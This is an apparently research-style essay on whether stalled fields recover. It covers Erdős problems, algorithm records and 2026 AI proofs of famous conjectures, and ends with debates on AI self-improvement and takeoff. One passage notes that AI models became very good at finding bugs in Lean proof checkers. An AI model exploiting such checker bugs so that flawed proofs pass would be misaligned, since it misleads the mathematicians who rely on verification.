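The rate can also jump when a new kind of searcher arrives. In August 2026 the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems from Paul Erdős's work, chose 68 open problems that seemed especially difficult and interesting. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of them as solved by 29 October, many in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. With a half-life of 117 years, the chance of even one being solved in three months would have been about 10%.

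Bloom's website provides a better comparison than famous conjectures. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month, including some that people had solved years before. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, which tracks the site, counted 640 unresolved problems that September, so somewhat under 1% of the open problems were changing status each month. At that rate, about two of the 68 problems, which were supposed to be the hard ones, would have changed status in three months. The earlier rate depended as much on who was searching as on the problems themselves.

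### What happened to algorithms and to technological records?

Sherry and Thompson took a broader sample from computer science. They found 113 families of algorithms in 57 textbooks, each family for solving one problem, such as sorting. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grew more slowly as the input got larger. About half of the families improved little or not at all, but 14% improved so much that problems that would have taken any computer far too long became practical to solve.

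Progress slowed after the 1970s. According to Liu, about a third of existing algorithm families improved in that decade, but only 7% did in the 2010s. Sherry and Thompson suggested several reasons: some algorithms were already as good as possible, the easy improvements were gone, or researchers had moved to approximate methods.

Liu checked the first of these by looking up the known limits for the same 113 families. For 64% of them, the best algorithm had already reached the limit, and another 15% were close to it. Much of the slowdown therefore came from families reaching their limits, though perhaps not all of it did. About eight families (7%) improved in the 2010s, and at most about 50 of the 113 still had room to improve when the decade began. So roughly a sixth to a fifth of the families that could improve did, still well below the third of all families that improved in the 1970s.

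These counts also have selection problems. Textbooks tend to cover problems that researchers understand well, so the share of finished problems is probably lower elsewhere. A family that never improved may simply have attracted little attention. In addition, about 15% of Liu's limits depend on unproven conjectures.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record has been rising by two a year, then goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

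Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred. Many of the earlier trends were too irregular to confirm a jump, and only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly departed from the earlier trend. On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years. The researchers looked for cases likely to contain jumps, and AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that they followed no formal procedure for choosing them, so the true rate for technology in general is probably lower.

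A breakthrough needn't cause a jump in performance, so a lack of jumps doesn't mean that a stalled technology has almost no chance of recovering. AI Impacts found no jump worth ten years of progress in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet won its contest in 2012. Progress can also continue while a record stays flat. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast. Grace explains that aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but this didn't affect the record until one could fly the whole distance.

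### The case that some fields are near their end

The science writer John Horgan has argued since *The End of Science* (1996) that the search for fundamental knowledge is running into limits. His argument is stronger than the usual complaint about falling productivity because it starts from the success of science. If the big bang and evolution by natural selection are true, nobody can discover them again. Later researchers can add detail, but the general outline of the universe and of life is like a map of the continents, and scientists may already have drawn most of it.

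The questions that remain may also be out of reach. In Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall*, Horgan argues that the strings and multiverses physicists have proposed are too small or too large for anyone ever to observe. A rough calculation supports the point about strings. Directly testing physics at the smallest scale that current theory suggests would take particles with about a million billion times the energy of those in the Large Hadron Collider. With the same magnets, the collider's 27-kilometre ring would have to be more than 2,000 light years around. Horgan adds that relativity, quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem set limits on what we can know, and that our brains evolved for reproduction, not for understanding quantum physics.

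In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon similarly argues that the century after 1870 was special because many of its improvements in living standards could happen only once. Homes acquired running water and electric light. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet airliner, and airliners today are no faster than those of the late 1950s. Infant mortality in the United States fell from about 100 deaths per thousand births in 1915 to fewer than six today, so no future medical advance can save more than six infants per thousand.

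Gordon's argument is very convincing for each of these improvements separately. It is weaker as a forecast for the whole economy, because nobody can list the inventions that haven't happened yet and check that they are small. Horgan's argument has a similar gap. The need for a giant collider limits one way of testing theories of physics, but evidence from the early universe might provide another. On some of Horgan's other examples, such as consciousness, researchers have made little progress, but nobody has shown that a limit exists.

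### Why have so many declarations of completion failed?

People who doubt such arguments often cite the physicist Albert Michelson. In a speech in Chicago in 1894, he said it seemed probable that most of the great underlying principles of physics were firmly established, and that future work would mainly apply them more precisely. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year, and radioactivity, the electron, quantum theory and relativity all followed by 1905. Michelson had helped carry out an experiment in 1887 whose result the established principles could not easily explain.

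At a 1971 workshop in Florida, a communications engineer gave what colleagues remember as the "coding is dead" talk. At the time, practical codes still needed far more power than Shannon's theory required.

These failures are a reason for caution, but they don't refute the next declaration. We tend to remember the embarrassing declarations and forget the correct ones, such as that there were no more continents to find. Some of the best-known examples are also not real. Many books repeat that the American patent commissioner Charles Duell said in 1899 that there was nothing left to invent, but there is no good evidence that he did.

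Past mistakes in declaring a field complete also don't show that it will never be complete. Suppose physicists declare their subject complete every 20 years, and it ends after 200. The first nine declarations are wrong and the tenth is right. Just before the tenth, the record is nine failures out of nine, the same as it would be if physics were never going to end. The failures do show that experts are bad at judging completeness from how well their present theories work. A new declaration on that basis therefore deserves little weight, but the failures give less reason to doubt one that rests on a proof or a complete map.

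Calling a stall permanent because it has lasted a long time is just as risky. Aristarchus proposed one of astronomy's central ideas, that the Earth goes round the Sun, in the third century BC, but about 1,800 years passed before Copernicus published a full theory of it. The claim in *Scientific stagnation* that geometry and astronomy stood still from the first century BC to the Renaissance is too strong, though, since Ptolemy wrote in the second century AD and Islamic astronomers later made better tables and instruments.

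Grace gives an even longer example. The Egyptians raised the record for the tallest structure from 62.5 metres to 146.5 in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. This stall clearly had little to do with any limit on how high people could build. By Laplace's rule, a stall that has already lasted 1,500 years has only about a 6% chance of ending in the next century, but a few stalls this old have ended.

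### What to check in a stalled field

A problem may look stalled only because few people have tried to solve it. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave language models 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. With a budget of $50 for each conjecture, one model proved or disproved 30% of them. Most had probably received little attention, so it would be misleading to call them stalled. For nearly half, the encyclopedia entry on the sequence listed no links or references.

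If people have tried hard, the most informative sign of whether a stall is permanent is the distance to a known limit. A code within 1% of Shannon's limit can barely improve, but one that needs twice the necessary power could still improve a lot. The known limit may overstate the room for improvement, however. In 2021 the exponent for matrix multiplication was about 2.37 and the only proven limit was 2, which suggested three times as much room as there really was. A limit also applies only to the problem as stated. Shannon's limit holds for a given channel, but mobile networks kept getting faster partly because engineers added antennas and radio frequencies.

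When nobody knows of a limit, the variety of failed methods matters more than the number of attempts. Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of being impossible, and any one approach has a 30% chance of solving it if it is possible. After five quite different approaches fail, the probability that it is impossible rises to 86%. If the five attempts are the same approach under different names, it rises only to 59%. Matrix multiplication before 2026 was closer to the second case, because every record for decades had come from one method.

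A new tool makes old failures less informative, because those attempts were made without it. The tool often helps with part of a problem before it solves the whole problem. Before AlphaFold, for example, teams had become much better at predicting which parts of a protein touch, although their main score had hardly improved.

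## What happened when AI was applied to problems that had resisted mathematicians for decades?

In 2026 AI systems settled several famous problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, including the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. The problems hadn't changed, so the results come close to testing what a new searcher can do where earlier ones had stalled. The test is imperfect because the AI systems could also use everything mathematicians had published by then, and some had enormous amounts of computing power.

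### The Unique Games Conjecture

The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed this conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of k values and each constraint links two variables, so that any value for one of them allows exactly one value for the other. For example, let x, y and z take values from 0 to 4, with 0 following 4 as on a clock, and require

x − y = 1, y − z = 2, z − x = 2

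If x is 0, then y must be 4 and z must be 2, and the last constraint holds too. If we change the last constraint to z − x = 3, any two of the three constraints can hold together, but not all three.

We can easily check whether every constraint can hold at once by trying each value for one variable, since that determines the rest. According to the conjecture, the problem becomes extremely hard once a few constraints may fail. If k is large enough, it would be *NP-hard* even to distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the constraints can hold from puzzles in which at most 1% can. This means that a fast method for distinguishing them would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The same would be true for percentages as close to 100% and 0% as we like.

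Many people cared about the conjecture because, if it is true, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is NP-hard for a range of practical problems (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). One such problem is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that we can't expect a fast method to guarantee more.

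In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra proved a weaker version of the conjecture, in which 50% replaces 99%. But many experts still doubted the full version, partly because a method from 2010 solved these puzzles faster than they had expected.

OpenAI released an AI proof on 6 October 2026. Proofs in this area usually replace each variable's value with a long codeword, then test the codeword by comparing a few of its entries. The classic choice, the *long code*, lists the answers to every possible yes-or-no question about the value, so ten possible values need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, told Aaronson that the AI proof uses a completely new code with a strange recursive construction, unlike the long code or its shorter successor. The AI proof also establishes the best possible limits for the network problem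 without relying on the conjecture.

Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without help from an AI. The paper relies on earlier work but doesn't discuss why that work can be used despite known impossibility results. She still thinks there may be a proof with a more natural code. A computer has checked a formal version of the proof, so the poor writing doesn't put the result in doubt.

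Human experts might also have found a proof of Unique Games. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer heard rumours of the AI proof on 11 September, and that three computer scientists then rushed to publish their own milestone.

### Computing with very little memory

The same release included a proof that L = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, enough to keep track of a few positions in the input. BPL is the corresponding class for programs that can also toss coins and may occasionally give a wrong answer.

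Coin flips seem useful when a program has little memory. In a maze with a million rooms, a program can wander at random, remembering little more than its current room and the number of steps so far, and will very probably find the exit if there is one. Omer Reingold showed in 2005 that a program can solve such mazes without coin flips, also using little memory. But for BPL as a whole, the best general method without coin flips needed about (log n)^1.5 bits of memory. For an input of a million bits, ignoring constant factors, that is 89 bits, compared with 20 for log n.

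The new proof closes this gap, so randomness adds no power here. Aaronson notes that the truth of L = BPL was never in serious doubt, although a community of researchers worked on proving it. They lacked a method, and decades of failure gave them little evidence about whether the statement was true.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. If each number were prime with that probability, independently of the others, the count of primes up to n would differ from the expected total by roughly √n. The hypothesis is that the actual count stays about that close to the prediction, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

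Riemann connected the size of this error to the zeros of the zeta function, the complex numbers at which it equals zero. The error grows roughly like n^r, where r is the largest real part of any zero, and the Riemann hypothesis is that r = 1/2. By 2020 computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros, but as with Fermat's exponents, no finite amount of checking could prove the hypothesis for all of them.

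Before 2026, nobody had proved that r was less than 1. OpenAI's October release included a proof that it is at most 7/8, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result limits the error in estimating that count to about 10²¹, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹².

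Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the full proof six weeks later, on 20 November, and credited much of it to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, which describes the proof as descended from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler, related problem. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution we want to count. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there are at most 100 solutions.

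Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge had found two ideas that worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided the search to a similar setting for the real one. Claude then proposed replacing the repeated zeros with a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one very symmetrical function into another. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline covers the 41 days from OpenAI's announcement of a related result on 6 October to 16 November, though he and Claude had been working together for months.

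The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles and proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several independent checkers also accepted the proof. Joachim Breitner wrote one of them, and he explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. His checker comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

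### Better attempts or more of them?

Several things changed at once. Each attempt by an AI model became more likely to succeed, and companies could pay for many more attempts. The models also cover more fields than any one mathematician knows, and computers can check their proofs. The effects of these changes are hard to separate, but some results help.

The best evidence that AI's attempts have improved comes from FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard math problems with known answers. The best model scored about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch revised the set in between, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain much of such a large gap.

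More attempts with the 2025 model would have been a poor substitute. In the software test by Brown and colleagues, each doubling of attempts added about five percentage points. At that rate, a model that solves 5% of problems in one attempt would need about 380,000 attempts per problem to solve 97.6%, and the gains would probably run out long before then.

Most of the October proofs came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful public service. If the failed attempts used as much computing on average, the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI tried would have needed the equivalent of about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro, roughly the number of hours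 six people work in a year.

But the model had room to try and abandon many ideas within a single attempt. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used between 1 and 20 million tokens, or pieces of words, and even 1 million tokens would fill about eight novels. A fairer comparison would give an older model the same three hours on the same problems. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better ideas and how much from longer thinking.

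OpenAI did use large numbers of agents for another famous result, its September proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the effort at 10,000 agents over 88 hours. If they all ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, compared with about three hours for a typical October result. The two figures may use different units, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

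OpenAI also had some reason to think there was an answer to find. It started work after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, had been solved.

The rumours came from real work. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reports that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had used AI to work on related problems for almost a year, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about this work had reached the company. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on drafts he and Alpöge had put into its coding tool. OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. Tao (2026) describes the two mathematicians' own results as an extension of an existing approach by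 Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so this stall may have been close to ending anyway.

### Breadth of knowledge and automatic checking

Breadth of knowledge probably helped with the Riemann hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Hardly anyone could learn all of that and still have time to use it. The October result about zeta also made two existing methods compatible, which is the kind of combination that specialists in separate fields can easily miss.

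Breadth explains less about the Unique Games Conjecture, because that proof needed a code nobody had seen before. Its effect is also hard to measure, because newer models tend to both know more and reason better. Training two otherwise similar models, one without the literature of a particular field, would be a more direct test.

Automatic checking seems to have mattered more for trusting proofs than for finding them. Translating the Navier–Stokes argument into Lean took another 17 hours after OpenAI's agents had found it. Only 42% of the October results had a complete Lean certificate when Leech and colleagues checked four days later. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Aaronson notes that several AI results have needed retractions, but none of those had a Lean certificate.

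People could hardly check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. On the day Alpöge released the proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same result that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft.

A certificate covers only the formal proof. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one. So the theorem can be correct even if the paper's argument has a gap.

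Some of the improvement in AI's ability may also depend on automatic checking, because a company can train a model on huge numbers of problems if a computer can mark the answers.

### What AI did not solve

The search for high-rank elliptic curves went much more like ordinary diminishing returns. The elliptic curve y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, which is another solution in fractions. Drawing more lines gives every fractional solution on this curve from the first one. The *rank* is the number of independent starting solutions that a curve needs, so this curve has rank 1.

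Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record reached 29 only in 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32. Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) that these searches used a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and the new records don't help settle the question.

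This is good evidence that AI doesn't produce a new idea for every problem. It is weaker evidence of a limit on progress, since three steps in about three months is far faster than one step in 18 years. The old technique could evidently be taken further than those 18 years suggested. The searchers may also have had little reason to look for a new technique while the old one was still setting records.

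Four of the seven Millennium problems were still open in late November:

- **P versus NP** asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.
- **The Hodge conjecture** concerns which features of certain geometric shapes come from algebraic equations.
- **The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture** links the rank of an elliptic curve to a function similar to zeta.
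- **The Yang–Mills mass gap** asks for a proof that, in the equations behind nuclear forces, the lightest particle has a mass above zero.

In September, OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem, according to a company statement quoted by Willison. They produced a proof for Navier–Stokes but did not solve the others under the same conditions, though Yam News reported that OpenAI had published partial results on the Hodge and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures. A different model and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis about ten weeks later, so one AI system's failure on a problem is weak evidence that the next will fail too.

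### How many attempts failed?

Companies have more reason to announce the problems their models solve than the ones they fail to solve. In August OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems. A mathematician posting on the social network Mastodon as theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get those ten results. If the rumour is true, the success rate was about 2%.

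In October OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried, which makes that release much more informative. The 372 problems with results were about 9% of the 4,000. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to only 63% of the 372, or roughly 234 problems. They also mention a success rate of 45% from an earlier announcement. The rate clearly depends on which problems a company includes:

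| Problems | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August release, by rumour | about 500 | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI's October release, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| OpenAI's October release, any result | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| Thomas Bloom's chosen Erdős problems | 68 | 17 | 25% |
| Millennium problems open at the start of 2026 | 6 | 2 | 33% |

The last two rows are better evidence about AI than the others because outsiders chose the problems. The Millennium list dates from 2000, so nobody could have picked its problems to suit a language model. If conjectures have a half-life of 117 years, as Bergal estimated, the chance of solving at least two of six in one year would be about one in 2,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test, whereas the famous problems AI solved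 earlier could have been ones that happened to be easy for it.

The list has only six problems, and the table can't show how many times each one was tried. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for just ten of the October proofs. For the roughly 3,600 problems without a result, we don't know whether the model came close, or whether ten times as much computing would have helped.

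### Did the proofs open up new work?

Some of these proofs have already made other results easier to reach. Four other papers in the October release cite the result about zeta, and Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann hypothesis begins with work from the same day. Another paper concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether a program could always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had tried to answer it by defining the whole numbers in terms of fractions in a particular way. According to Leech and colleagues, the AI proof avoids that step but depends on two other new results from the release.

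It is less clear how much people will learn. In early September Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could arrive in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". He pointed out that engineers already simulate fluids well, so an answer would have little direct practical use. Much of the problem's value lay in the methods people might develop while working on it.

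When several AI-assisted results appeared on 20 November, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked them by how well "digested" they were. A readable proof about fluids came first, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came last. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas in the Riemann proof. For these problems, the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to understanding them. If future AI systems can build on proofs that nobody understands, this may not slow discovery much, but it will limit what human mathematicians contribute.

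### Would this work in a laboratory?

Mathematics has an unusually good test for success. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 ideas and ten of them are right. If the ideas are complete formal proofs, a proof checker can accept the ten and reject the other 990. In biology, an experiment might detect 80% of the right ideas and wrongly support 5% of the wrong ones. It would pass eight right ideas and about 50 wrong ones, so only about 14% of those that passed would be right.

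Repeating the experiment would remove most of the mistakes, but a clinical trial can take years, whereas volunteers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day. A better searcher could still help a lot by suggesting 100 ideas of which 50 are right. The same experiment would then pass 40 right ideas and two or three wrong ones. We can't tell from the proofs of 2026 whether AI can choose hypotheses that well, because in mathematics a model can be wrong much more often and still succeed.

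## Can a history made by unchanging human brains predict what a changing intelligence would do?

The AI systems that settled famous mathematical problems in 2026 were better searchers than earlier ones partly because companies had trained better models. A system that designed and trained its own successors would improve the searcher during the search. Recorded history has no example of this apart from small experiments such as EURISKO, and people disagree about whether we can use the history of technology to predict how fast the improvement would be.

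### One kind of brain

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that people made all the technological progress in known history with essentially the same kind of brain. Farming, writing and computers each helped people to discover more, but nobody could use those discoveries to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. The record therefore shows what one kind of mind can do as its tools and knowledge improve, but not what a better mind would add. Similarly, a farmer who has sown the same seed for fifty years with more and more fertiliser has learned almost nothing about how much better seed would improve the harvest.

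Suppose human engineers double the speed of computer chips every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after that 9 months, and the one after that 4.5. All the doublings together would take 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen, because chips would reach physical limits and because he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. The example shows that the doubling time depends on the engineers as well as the chips, so we shouldn't expect it to stay at 18 months when the engineers change.

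Economists call this problem the *Lucas critique*. Until the 1970s, high inflation tended to coincide with low unemployment. The American central bank then tried to exploit this relationship by accepting more inflation, but employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the relationship shifted. Robert Lucas concluded that predicting the effect of a new policy requires a model of why people behave as they do, because the old pattern may depend on the old policy.

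Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to apply this lesson. He wrote that it is very easy to invent new theories about distant events, so we should rely on ideas that have already worked on things we can measure. He therefore forecast the effects of AI from past jumps in economic growth. Yudkowsky replied that other people choose other precedents and get other answers, but conceded that curves nobody can observe directly leave much room for error.

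I think the constant-brain argument is right but limited. If human brains stayed the same throughout history, then slow historical progress is poor evidence of whether a better mind would be slow or fast. Evidence for large gains has to come from somewhere else.

### What human evolution suggests

Evolution did change the brain. By Yudkowsky's rough dates, about 3.2 million years separate the early human relative *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. If each big improvement in the brain had needed ten times as much evolution as the last, the second step would have taken 32 million years. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the names of fossils are arbitrary markers, but brain size also grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate.

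His more interesting argument is about energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would tend to keep the saving, and brains would shrink as they became more efficient. Instead, they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better-designed brains seem to have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

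The mathematics of evolution also limits how quickly the benefits can have shrunk. If a mutation gives its bearers a fractional advantage s in reproduction, it has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population. In a population of N, this takes about

2 × ln(N) / s generations

A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000 has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 768 generations to do so. With a 0.03% advantage, the chance falls to 0.06%, and spreading takes about 77,000 generations, or nearly two million years. So if each improvement to the brain had helped much less than the one before, the brain would have nearly stopped evolving.

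This limit applies to reproductive advantage, which may be a poor guide to problem-solving ability. If people prefer mates who seem slightly cleverer than their rivals, a tiny difference in ability can greatly affect how many children someone has, but it gives no similar advantage to a machine working on protein structures. Selection for intelligence also probably became stronger over time, so the accelerating growth in brain size doesn't show that improvements became easier. Yudkowsky makes both points himself, and adds that we can only observe a planet on which intelligence did evolve, however unlikely that was.

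The evidence also stops at the human level. It suggests that returns did not diminish sharply between apes and people, but an AI that can do its own research starts about where the evidence ends.

### When the searcher does the improving

Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors from outside, and it didn't work any faster as the brains got better. Suppose a mind's ability rises in proportion to the total work put into improving it. With a constant amount of outside work each year, its ability rises by the same amount every year. But if the mind does this work itself, doubling its ability doubles the work it can do in a year, which doubles its yearly gain, so its ability grows exponentially.

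A simple equation covers this case and several others:

dI/dt = A × I^a

Here I is the system's ability to do research on itself, A is a constant, and a measures how strongly the pace of improvement depends on the system's current ability. Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* derives the equation from a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the pace of improvement is the ability applied to the task divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. The value of a is 1 if difficulty stays constant, and 0 if difficulty rises in proportion to ability, because the two then cancel.

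The percentage growth rate is A × I^(a−1), so it falls as ability rises if a is below 1, stays constant if a is 1, and increases if a is above 1. The table shows a system that starts with an ability of 1 and grows at 10% a year at first:

| a | After 5 years | After 15 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 148 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 16 | infinite from year 20 |
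| 2 | 2.0 | infinite from year 10 | infinite from year 10 |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the last two rows only mean that growth accelerates until something outside the equation stops it, which can happen early. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, mentions a 1960 model of world population that fitted the past and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. It is also hard to tell the systems in the table apart early on, because after five years the one that will take off is barely ahead of the one that will always slow down.

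Yudkowsky expects a self-improving mind either to stall or to take off, with only a narrow range in between. The equation shows why a system that will eventually take off might look stalled at first. If a is 2 and the system starts with an ability of 0.01, its ability initially grows by only 0.1% a year and takes 500 years to double. If the same system starts with an ability of 1, it is ten years from runaway growth.

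EURISKO fits the part of this prediction about systems that stall. It made some useful new rules but introduced bugs whenever it tried to rewrite its core. Recent AI progress doesn't test the prediction well, because Yudkowsky was describing systems without outside help, and people have given today's models new designs, data and enormous amounts of hardware.

### Were language and abstract thought one-time gains?

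People have gone to the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from better individual brains, because humans are also far more numerous and can pass on what they learn. If most of the human advantage came from language, that gain could happen only once, and we shouldn't expect another like it from an AI with a better brain than ours.

Yudkowsky gives a numerical version of this objection. It assumes that a civilisation's achievements depend on how much thinking its members combine. If 1,000 people share 1% of their thinking, they combine the work of ten people, which is more than any of 100 million isolated people can do alone. But 1,000 people who share everything combine only 1,000 people's work, while 100 million who share 1% combine the work of a million. In this example, some communication is much better than none, but perfect communication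 can't make up for a much smaller population.

The conclusion changes if we look at knowledge passing from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation learns a share p of what the last one knew and discovers one new unit. The stock of knowledge settles at 1/(1 − p) units. It rises only from 1 to 2 as p goes from zero to 50%, but from 10 to 100 as p goes from 90% to 99%. Most of the gain comes as p approaches 100%, so AI systems that can copy everything they know would benefit enormously.

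Another version of the objection, about abstract thought, is that people can learn algebra while a chimpanzee can't grasp the number thirty-seven, so perhaps we have already crossed the only threshold that matters. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing than the argument about language, because many people try and fail to learn linear algebra. Given unlimited time, a person could in principle simulate a great mathematician's brain with pencil and paper and still not understand the mathematics.

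Yudkowsky's general reply is that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains have kept coming. He accepts that our ancestors crossed important thresholds but doubts that they crossed all of them. We can't copy a skill directly into another brain, add neurons at will or rewrite our own mental code. These limits are a good reason to expect that more one-time gains are possible, but they don't show how large those gains would be. Yudkowsky admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims of this kind.

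### Chollet's self-improving AI

Chollet modelled science as a pool of discoveries that researchers empty, then calculated in *The Singularity is not coming* how an AI that researches AI would progress. In the calculation, the AI's speed is proportional to its total knowledge, but each discovery adds less knowledge than the one before by a constant factor. Chollet concluded that progress would fall towards zero unless the AI received exponentially growing resources.

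For example, suppose the first discovery adds 100 units of knowledge and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total goes 100, 150, 175 and so on, but never reaches 200. The AI therefore never becomes more than twice as fast as it was after its first discovery. Making the AI a thousand times faster from the start would only bring the total close to 200 sooner.

Assuming that gains shrink by a constant factor therefore assumes the conclusion, because it limits the total the AI could ever learn. Chollet almost says so when he calls the result intuitive if we admit that "there is only so much that one can discover about intelligence". That may be true, but the calculation is no evidence for it and doesn't establish how high the limit is. If each discovery adds 99% as much as the last, the limit is 10,000 units instead of 200. Chollet accepts that progress could be exponential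 for a while if there are enough big discoveries to make.

Chollet took the constant factor from his simulation of a scientific field, but its results fit a square-root rule much better. Under that rule, researchers of fixed ability need 100 times as much time to learn ten times as much. An AI whose speed is proportional to its knowledge needs only ten times as much time, so it progresses at a constant rate until the discoveries run out (the row with a equal to 0 in the table). The simulation therefore predicts neither an explosion nor early stagnation, even for an AI with fixed hardware.

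### Is civilisation already improving itself?

Chollet made a broader case in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which Yudkowsky quoted passage by passage in a reply for MIRI. Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, institutions and culture. People have used these tools to make better tools for thousands of years, so he considered civilisation a self-improving system already, and better brains one more improvement to it. He argued that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, which is why science has advanced at a roughly constant rate.

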